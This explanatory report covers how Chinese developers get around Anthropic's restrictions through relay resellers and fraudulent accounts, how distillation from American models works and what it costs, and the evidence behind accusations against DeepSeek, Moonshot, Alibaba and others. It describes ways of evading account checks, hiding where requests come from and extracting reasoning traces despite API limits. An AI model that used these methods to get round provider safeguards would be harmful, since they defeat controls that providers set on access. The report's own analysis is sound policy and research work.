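The findings rest on unnamed sources, but five employees described ByteDance's scheme, and Anthropic responded by restating its policy and describing its enforcement. Other reporters had found similar demand for Claude. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred it to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*). The Information wrote that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" through businesses that got around its restrictions. These accounts establish that the use was common, but not how many engineers were involved or how much of their work depended on Claude.

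### Relay services as a market

Relay services take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a trade that operates openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, with community lists that rank sellers by price and reliability. The customers include students, professors, hobbyists, application developers and some businesses.

Customers who buy through relays pay less than customers in permitted countries. A relay usually charges one yuan, or roughly 14 US cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Qian put the usual discount at 70% to 90%.

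Qian describes several ways resellers can undercut their own supplier. They obtain capacity cheaply, for instance from discounted or shared accounts and sometimes from accounts bought with stolen cards. Some pass requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. They can also save and sell the conversations that pass through their servers. A coding agent's conversations are useful for training another model because they contain real engineering problems and working solutions. Income from selling conversations is the least certain, because Qian could not verify that resellers do this systematically, but did find Chinese developers who said they do and collections of Claude's outputs online with no clear origin.

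There is better evidence that relays substitute other models for the ones they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 relay services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them in detail. They sent the same questions to the relays and the official APIs. They also fingerprinted the models by comparing their replies to specially chosen prompts with those of known models. Of the 24 connections they tested, 11 failed the fingerprint check and three more gave replies that differed substantially from the official model's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, while what the relays sold as the same model answered about 37% correctly.

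A fingerprint match is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test. Their benchmarks also covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so they are only indirect evidence about relays that sell Claude. But a buyer has no easy way to tell an honest seller from a dishonest one. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time of writing.

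Researchers accept these risks surprisingly often. Zhang and colleagues looked at papers from two leading 2024 conferences and found 92 projects whose public code called a commercial language model. The code for 21 of them used at least one relay. A published result about "GPT" or "Gemini" may therefore describe a different model, which could mislead readers who have never used a relay.

Large Chinese AI groups generally avoid relays, according to the Financial Times. They fear that an operator will store or resell their prompts and that a competitor will learn from them.

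Anthropic says it has disrupted relay networks. The trade survives partly because different people supply the accounts, run the relays and find the customers, so closing one relay leaves the rest of the chain in place. Qian thought a replacement could be running within hours. Relays that have not registered as AI services are also illegal in China. Chinese police have taken action against relay services, but Qian judged that the authorities had not been especially motivated to stop developers from using American models, and that most small relays escaped punishment.

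### The hidden check in Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic also added code to Claude Code that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese laboratory, using clues such as the time zone set on the user's computer. Anthropic did not tell users about the code, and it became a controversy that summer when reports of it began to circulate.

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it an experiment to stop account abuse and distillation, and said that stronger safeguards had since replaced it (The Decoder). Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July and told them to delete all Claude models. The instruction to delete must have meant the software that connects to Claude, because the models run on the provider's computers.

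A time zone reveals little compared with what a coding agent already receives, which can include most of a company's source code. The stronger objection is about trust, because a customer who gives a program that much access needs to know what it does, and one undisclosed check makes it reasonable to wonder about others. Anthropic has explained the purpose of the code but not why it kept the code hidden, though the check would presumably catch fewer suspects if they knew about it.

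Alibaba had other reasons to be hostile. In June Anthropic had accused it of a large distillation campaign, and Anthropic's rule already barred Alibaba's staff from using Claude. Alibaba's own ban may still have been more effective than Anthropic's, because an employer can inspect its engineers' computers, refuse their expense claims and discipline them, while an engineer whose account Anthropic closes can try to open another.

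### Identity checks and their cost to lawful customers

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Qian described Claude as the first major consumer AI platform to check identities this thoroughly. Anthropic also refuses payments from Chinese banks. OpenAI did not require the same identity check, so the Beijing founder who lost Claude Code could quickly switch to Codex.

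An identity check confirms who holds an account, but not who employs that person or who owns the employer, and the majority-ownership rule depends on those facts. One of the 30 Singapore engineers in the example above could truthfully answer every question about identity and location and still work for a firm that Anthropic bars.

Suspensions are more common. Users in China often report on social media that Anthropic has closed their accounts without warning, according to WIRED. Those users were breaking Anthropic's rules, but enforcement also inconveniences other people. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, a customer who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one, such as China, and may see the same error after coming home.

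Business customers do some of the enforcement themselves. In *Best practices for preventing usage from banned countries*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer with servers in a permitted country and users all over the world asked whether the app had to block people in barred countries. Another participant answered that it did, but knew of no established way to do it and said developers had to work it out for themselves. A large software company can assign a team to this, but a small one may block more countries than it needs to.

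The number of lawful customers who lose access by mistake is unknown. Without it, it is hard to judge whether stricter checks do more good than harm. Anthropic has the best information about both, but it also has an interest in the answer.

### What changes when a ban leaks

A ban may stop a laboratory from collecting training data even if individual engineers can get around it. An engineer needs only one working account and can switch to another tool if it closes. A laboratory that wants to train on Claude's outputs needs millions of them, which requires many accounts and gives the provider more activity to detect. In October 2026 Anthropic said that it had cut the amount of data distillers obtained by about 90% to 99%, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美媒：中国企业转向蒸馏Gemini模型 谷歌将加强防堵*. Anthropic cannot count what it fails to detect, so the true reduction could be smaller. Its claim has some support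 from a person familiar with Z.ai's plans, who told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly why Z.ai's next flagship model was late (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

Some of the demand moved to Google. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cited people with direct knowledge of the matter, who said in December 2026 that Chinese developers were rushing to distil Google's latest models because Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder targets. Google DeepMind had noticed an abnormal surge in use that fitted this pattern, and was closing suspect accounts and preparing further defences. One provider's safeguards still protect that provider, but they are worth less to the United States as a whole if a comparable model is easier to reach through another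 American company.

Relays are cheap, but the ban still affects ordinary users, who can't be sure which model answered, expose their code to a stranger, and may lose the service overnight. Those risks are tolerable for a side project, but a company that promises its customers a working product can't build it on a relay. This may be why the documented workarounds mostly involve engineers' tools rather than features the public uses.

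Reselling Claude also carries more legal risk than using it. For the companies in the Financial Times investigation, the likely penalty was a closed account. A relay operator in China is running an unregistered AI service, and the legal risk grows with the size of the business. Among users, a large Chinese group with subsidiaries, auditors and customers abroad has more reason than a student to avoid a documented breach of contract, and it can lawfully use GPT or Gemini instead. As long as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft keep selling to such groups, Anthropic's refusal narrows their choice of American models but does little to reduce their overall access to them.

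## What does a developer gain by training on another company's model?

A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs gets worked examples for far less than people would charge to write them. The examples help most at the start of post-training, or when the developer trains its model on an unfamiliar subject, because a model that almost never solves a kind of problem can't improve by practising it. They do not replace pretraining. Researchers have measured the gain mostly on small models, where it ranges from less than one percentage point to more than fifty, depending on the test.

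### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for a company to make its own models cheaper to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, all at Google, wanted to transfer what a large, slow model had learned to a small one. A model that classifies pictures gives every possible label a probability, including the wrong ones. It may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the chance it gives to a carrot. Ordinary training uses only the correct label, while in distillation the small model learns from all the probabilities, so it also learns which things resemble each other.

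The large model computes a score z for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities q:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and less than 0.01%, so the wrong labels barely affect training. At T = 5 they become 70%, 21% and 9%, and the student has something to learn from. Training then adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that shrinks as the student's probabilities p approach the teacher's:

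L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

In a test on handwritten digits, a large model made 67 errors. A small model made 146, but only 74 when it was trained on the probabilities the large model gave to each digit. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small model's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, though they used the test itself to choose the size of the correction. The small model had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large model gave to "3" when shown other digits.

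A language model writes each token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and choosing one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne, while the student assigns them 60%, 30% and 10%. The loss, using natural logarithms, is about 0.60. It would fall to 0.38, its minimum for this example, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

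### When the API returns only text

A customer of an American API normally receives the finished text without the full set of probabilities behind it. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out a version for machine translation that needs only the teacher's text. The student minimises

L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | question, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives each one after reading the question and the tokens before it. If the teacher answered "Canberra", the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and training pushes the student's probability for Canberra towards 100%. The student no longer learns that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. A developer can recover some of this by sending the same question many times. Out of a thousand answers, about 900 would be Canberra, 80 Sydney and 20 Melbourne,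 and the average loss would again be about 0.60.

A student model can still learn well without the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush trained students on a single translation of each sentence by the teacher. Between German and English, that translation accounted on average for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. These students still translated better from English to German than students trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, and about as well from Thai to English.

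Developers use the same formula to train on any other text, so a team that can fine-tune a model needs no new software to distil one. The formula works even if the teacher and student split text into tokens differently, as models from different companies usually do. It also explains why developers want reasoning traces. A bare answer of "42" gives the student one or two tokens to learn from, while a worked solution can give it thousands, including the steps that led to the answer.

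### The teacher as task writer and grader

Nathan Lambert wrote in an August 2026 review, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that collecting the prompts is now often the hardest part of distillation, especially for tasks that come with a software environment in which the model can act.

A developer can also use another company's model to write training material. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues started with ten factual questions and their answers. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five randomly chosen examples and asked for similar but different ones, until they had 6,000 more. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a larger process. GPT-4 and GPT-4o generated material in languages other than Chinese, and the team refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models. In February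 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems. The plans helped train a smaller model to organise such work (Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Suppose the student tries a problem four times and the teacher scores the attempts 9, 6, 5 and 4, for an average of 6. In a common form of the method, training makes the 9-point attempt more likely, leaves the 6-point attempt alone and makes the other two less likely. The student picks up the teacher's preferences, including bad ones such as favoring long answers.

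Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories gain much from using the strongest American models as graders, because grading is unreliable and the models are too expensive. A developer can reuse a worked answer in many training runs, but a grade applies to only one attempt by one version of the model being trained. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads, so reading ten million attempts of 4,000 tokens each would cost $320,000, not counting the grades it writes. A large company could afford that, so unreliability seems the better objection. A developer can check mathematics and code without a foreign model, so it would need one mainly for work that is harder to grade reliably.

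### Ten thousand examples from Shanghai

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that used very little data. OpenAI had recently released its o1 models, which reason at length before answering. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, OpenAI showed only a summary of the reasoning, so the team prompted the model to expand on the summary.

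The researchers had collected answers to mathematical problems, and they selected about 5,000 in which the model reviewed and corrected its own work. They used GPT-4o mini to translate these into Chinese. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, on the combined set of 10,750 examples in the two languages.

Three experts then scored answers to 100 general questions, many of them about long-term planning. The average rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other, although all the training examples were mathematics. The model also became a little better at rejecting false premises. Its factual knowledge did not improve, and on one set of Chinese questions its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. Huang and colleagues traced much of this drop to longer reasoning in which the model imitated the use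 of a search engine, though it had no means of checking facts, and made up the results.

In a separate mathematics experiment, the team used o1-mini as the teacher and a Qwen model specialised in mathematics as the student. The student solved 13 of 30 problems from a difficult American competition, against 12 for o1-preview. The paper's title says the student surpassed o1-preview, but the margin was only one problem. The student also remained well behind its teacher, which solved 21, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* pointed out.

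### What a million answers cost

Lambert says a fine-tuning dataset usually has around a million prompts. If each answer is 4,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,000 words, the developer must buy 4 billion output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same, so the answers would cost $160,000 with either model. Prompts of 500 tokens each would add $4,000.

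A developer can spend much less by training on a cheaper model's output. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens (Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026)), while the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Flash cost $0.28 in mid-2026, according to Forkast. Gudibande and colleagues paid crowd workers about $15 an hour to compare answers, which gives a rough minimum for the cost of human writers.

| Who writes the answers | Price | Cost of a million answers |
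|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 per million tokens | $160,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 per million tokens | $40,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.28 per million tokens | $1,120 |
| People, at one hour per answer | $15 per hour | $15 million |

On these assumptions the best American models are more than 90 times cheaper than people. The true ratio is probably higher, because few people can write a 3,000-word solution to a hard problem in an hour, and they charge more than crowd workers. At $100 an hour the human answers would cost $100 million. Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, notes that Western laboratories pay for such work through suppliers such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which earn billions of dollars from it. Beren thinks China has plenty of experts who could do this work, and suspects its laboratories prefer distillation because it is much cheaper,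 and less trouble than managing people.

The actual bill can be higher than $160,000. A developer that throws away half the answers pays twice as much for each one it keeps, and examples of a coding agent's work cost far more. At the $15.47 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5.2, 10,000 tasks would cost about $155,000 and a million would cost about $15.5 million. Buying through a relay would cost less, but the developer might get answers from a weaker model.

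Pretraining costs far more than training on answers bought from another company's model. Suppose a developer pretrains its model on 20 trillion tokens at a computing cost of $50 million. Training takes about the same amount of computing per token in either stage, so one pass through 4 billion tokens of bought answers would cost about $10,000 in computing. The developer still cannot skip pretraining, because the answers are not much use without a capable pretrained model. Buying them saves the cost of human demonstrations and some of the trial and error of post-training.

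A Chinese company short of chips also saves computing capacity, because the American provider's chips produce the answers it trains on. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can pay once for an expensive answer to a hard question and train on it as often as it likes.

### How much students improve

Gudibande and colleagues tested a belief that many people in the technology industry held in early 2023, that cheap imitation would soon erase the lead of companies such as OpenAI. They trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming the models improved little or not at all, and some got worse with more data. The models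 had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had often missed their factual errors. The expert scores in the Shanghai project may have the same weakness. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

In the same experiments, a student model trained on the 6,000 generated questions came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type of question. Imitation worked for a narrow skill that the examples covered well, but not for copying a whole model.

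Base models have since improved, and developers now train on long reasoning traces as well as finished answers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the traces add. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the outputs of several teacher models. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

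| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Traces from an open model with 7 billion parameters | about 57% | about 15% |

The starting scores are so low that some of the gain probably came from learning how to present an answer. That can't explain most of the result on GSM8K, though, because a student model trained on final answers without the solution steps reached only 3.43%. On MATH, the commercial traces added between 0.8 and 5.1 points over final answers alone. A model this small may be unable to learn from harder solutions, however many it is trained on.

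*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than a thousand experiments on what makes a good set of training examples. Training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the final set, 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science, raised its average score across twelve benchmarks from 24.0 to 55.3. Its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 8.0 to 53.3.

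Several of their findings go against common practice. Drawing questions from the one or two best sources worked better than mixing sixteen. Collecting sixteen different answers to each question was about as useful as collecting answers to many more questions, so a developer can get more training data from a small set of good questions. Removing answers that looked wrong brought no significant benefit, which lowers the cost of distillation because the developer can keep nearly everything it buys.

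The student models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 400 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, and a laboratory that builds a model that large has other ways to improve it. The percentages therefore show that the method works, but not how much it would improve a Chinese company's flagship model.

### A start for reinforcement learning

Examples distilled from another company's model mostly prepare a modern flagship model for reinforcement learning. If a model solves a certain kind of problem only once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and without a success, reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen. If worked examples raise its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 96%, and the model can then improve through reinforcement learning.

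Lambert and Beren both see the main benefit in the first round of fine-tuning. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer could buy a frontier model's answers to some physics questions and fine-tune its own model on them. It would still need more data, more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that distillation matters less than it once did, because these later stages now contribute more of the final performance.

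Beren goes further and argues that the first step is not essential. A laboratory can have its own model make many attempts and train it on the best ones, although this uses more computing power. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a pretrained model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, though the result was less polished. Beren thinks the harder problems are building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on and checking answers reliably, and a foreign model's answers do little to solve either.

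Both argue against people who credit distillation with most of China's progress, and Beren's company distils other models too. Their account of the mechanism is still persuasive, at least for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. It is weaker for tasks such as writing a legal memo, where there is no automatic check and good examples are harder to replace.

### What limits the student

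The 2023 experiments found that the student's base model limits how much it can absorb. The gains also depend on which subjects the training data covers. The model that Guha and colleagues trained improved greatly in mathematics, programming and science, but its score fell from 12.7 to 10.2 on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

Huang and colleagues' claim that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher is roughly right for a developer that only imitates, but too strong for one that continues with reinforcement learning. The student then learns from its own successes, some of which may be on problems the teacher fails. Their other concern is harder to answer: researchers who get their results from a stronger model may not learn how to produce such results themselves, and would then have to wait for someone else's next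 breakthrough.

Timing also limits what a developer can gain. A developer can learn only from a model that is already available, and then needs time to collect answers and train on them. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Old answers also become less useful as models improve. The examples from o1 taught a 2024 model useful habits, but a laboratory whose own model now reasons better than o1 would gain little from them. Switching to a newer teacher is also hard, because leading open projects have had great difficulty adapting their training methods to the strongest models.

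Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how much of a model's reasoning customers can see, in some cases by replacing it with a summary. Lambert says the data would be very hard to train on without the original reasoning, and that developers get that reasoning by working around the intended behaviour of the API. Allouah and colleagues found that training on summaries from commercial models still produced a substantial improvement, though less than training on full traces. The usefulness of a summary may depend on the task. It can include every important step of a school arithmetic problem, but it leaves out most of those in a long proof. A coding agent also has to show its customer the files it changed and the commands it ran, however much of its reasoning it hides.

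A provider can also alter its model's output to make it less useful for training, but this affects paying customers too. Allouah and colleagues tested one such defence on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. It cut the student's accuracy from about 57% to 34%, but it also lowered the teacher's from 87% to 82% and made the teacher take almost three times as long to answer. Giving more weight to the most useful examples in training brought the student's accuracy back up to nearly 52%. Providers therefore also rely on finding and closing suspicious accounts, which does not make the product worse for other customers.

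### Open-weight teachers

None of these defences applies when a developer can download the teacher's weights. The developer can then run the model on its own computers, read the whole reasoning trace and ask as many questions as its chips allow. It also gets the probabilities that an API withholds, so it can return to the original form of distillation.

The probabilities are particularly useful in on-policy distillation, a technique that Lambert says is becoming more important in post-training. The student generates its own answer, and the teacher's probabilities show how likely the teacher would have been to choose each token. Training can then correct the student at the exact point where it went wrong. A developer that has only a closed model's finished answers can't do this.

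A weaker open model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. Guha and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 points higher on a test of graduate-level science and 23 points higher on a set of engineering entrance exams. But models trained on QwQ-32B's outputs scored about two points higher on average than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, and the team chose QwQ-32B as the teacher for its final dataset. In the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, the open teacher with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the three commercial ones. However, the commercial teachers were cheaper models, not the companies' best, and the tests were easy by current standards, so the result does not show that a small open model can replace Fable 5.2 as a teacher.

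For ordinary mathematics and programming, a Chinese laboratory can probably get most of what it needs from open-weight models, many of them Chinese. ByteDance's researchers had this in mind when they asked to learn from Kimi K3. Critics suspect that some open models were themselves distilled from American models and pass on their abilities, which people in the field call "distillation washing". Even if that is true, an American company can't remove what those models have already learned by closing an account today.

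Closed American models are still better teachers for tasks that no open model can do, such as the hardest physics problems or software projects that take days. The training examples a laboratory most wants are therefore also the most expensive, and it still needs access to an American provider to get them.

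## What is the evidence that Chinese developers trained on American models?

There is strong evidence that several Chinese companies collected the outputs of American models in bulk, and some of it comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. The evidence on how much those outputs improved the companies' released models is much weaker. The largest figures come from Anthropic, which can see the requests sent to Claude but only part of what Chinese laboratories do with the answers. OpenAI and the US government have made similar accusations. The Chinese government rejects them, and the companies have mostly said nothing.

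### OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The Cipher Brief reported that OpenAI and Microsoft soon began looking into whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's models, and that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it may have. Microsoft was meanwhile offering R1 to its cloud customers.

There was little public evidence at that stage. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, later told a House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He pointed to a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model (Mahmood). But "external data" could mean data from many sources, not necessarily OpenAI.

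On 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had linked accounts to DeepSeek employees who hid where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The News.

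A provider can see accounts and requests most clearly, so OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek staff were collecting outputs is more reliable than any claim about which model they trained. A lab can also collect answers automatically to test its own model against them, which is how ByteDance explained its remaining use of GPT in 2023.

### Anthropic's first count

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of together generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

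Lambert puts the size of a fine-tuning dataset at about a million prompts. By that measure, MiniMax had enough material for several datasets and DeepSeek had about a seventh of one. DeepSeek's requests may still have been useful, because some asked Claude to grade answers against a marking guide for use in reinforcement learning. Others asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would be safe under Chinese censorship.

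Volume alone cannot separate distillation from ordinary work by people evading a ban, because a hundred engineers who each sent 50 requests a day to a coding agent would also produce 150,000 exchanges in a month. Anthropic relied on the pattern of the requests. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

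To identify the companies, Anthropic compared network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other American companies had seen the same users on their own services. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign matched the company's published product plans, and Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The links to particular employees are much better evidence than this quick switch, since ordinary coding customers also move quickly to new models.

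### Alibaba, and the September figures

Before the summer of 2026, large platforms had mostly escaped these accusations. Kevin Xu argued on his blog Interconnected that the platforms needed distillation less than independent laboratories did because they could train on data from their other businesses. He added that Anthropic would already have named them if it had caught them.

On 10 June Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a news report carried by Euronext. OpenAI also suspended Alibaba-affiliated users in June, which supports Anthropic's accusation if OpenAI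 relied on its own records.

Anthropic published much larger numbers in September. The totals and periods below come from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Each daily average is the total divided by the number of days in the period, assuming for Alibaba and Moonshot that the count covers all 92 days from May to July.

| Developer | Exchanges, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
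|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek ranks third by total exchanges and second by daily average, but both rankings are uncertain because its figures cover two weeks that may have been the whole campaign or only the busiest part of a longer one. Three months at the same rate would come to about 80 million exchanges, more than three times Moonshot's total.

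The exchanges also vary in length and purpose, from a short grade to what may be a long stretch of programming. Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, so its total overstates the number of new answers it obtained. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems as well as to produce training data, and it is unclear whether the 151 million exchanges include that work.

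No count is available for two other companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Qian had heard about this trade from developers but could not verify it. Anthropic also said that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a relay service that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that the purpose was to harvest conversations. That is plausible, although a relay can also make money by reselling access.

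The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together, and they are hard to reconcile. If the June count was complete, more than 120 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June, at over 2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic put Alibaba's peak at nearly 3 million a day, but the June count averaged only 640,000 a day. Either Alibaba sharply increased its collection after Anthropic had begun to expose it, or Anthropic's later count included traffic that it had not attributed to Alibaba in June. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so dividing the traffic between the companies takes some judgement. The totals are best treated as rough estimates.

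### Requests meant for Kimi and DeepSeek

Anthropic claimed that some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were getting answers from Claude. Over ten days, it said, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 of its customers' requests, mostly to Claude Opus, a tier below Fable. Moonshot presented Claude's answers as Kimi's and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

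According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar to selected customers who were using its models inside coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi kept its customers' sessions with its MiMo models and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi had shown Claude's answers to those customers.

A developer would have good reason to do this, because real customers supply realistic prompts for free. Moonshot's 300,000 requests in ten days average 30,000 a day, about an eighth of its daily average for the summer. If those ten days were typical, most of its summer traffic came from other sources.

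The requests, which Anthropic could read, included companies' internal documents and material from Chinese police and military users, who are unlikely to have knowingly sent it to an American company. This is good evidence that somebody redirected the requests. That could in principle have been a dishonest reseller of Kimi or DeepSeek rather than the developers, since many customers came through third-party routing services. But resellers who cheat normally substitute a cheap model for an expensive one, and replacing Kimi with Claude Opus would do the opposite.

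Moonshot declined to comment on the claim, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Jacob Klein, who heads threat research at Anthropic, told Bloomberg that an American company would face a large privacy scandal if it did the same.

### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI said in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies developed AI, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The table follows the summary in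 SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | American models include | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7 to Opus 4.1, GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o | Training Kimi K3 and K2 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service and agent work in Qwen |
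| MiniMax | Claude Sonnet and Opus, Gemini | Training M2 |
| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-5 variants | Coding and agent work in Step 4 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The agencies relied partly on information from the companies. Their account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches what Anthropic had published in February, and they cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. They must also have had other sources, because Anthropic cannot see traffic to Gemini or Grok, and its two disclosures did not accuse StepFun.

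DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all came out later, so DeepSeek could have used them only for the revised versions it released afterwards. The accusation that it trained the original V3 and R1 on American models can therefore apply only to older American models.

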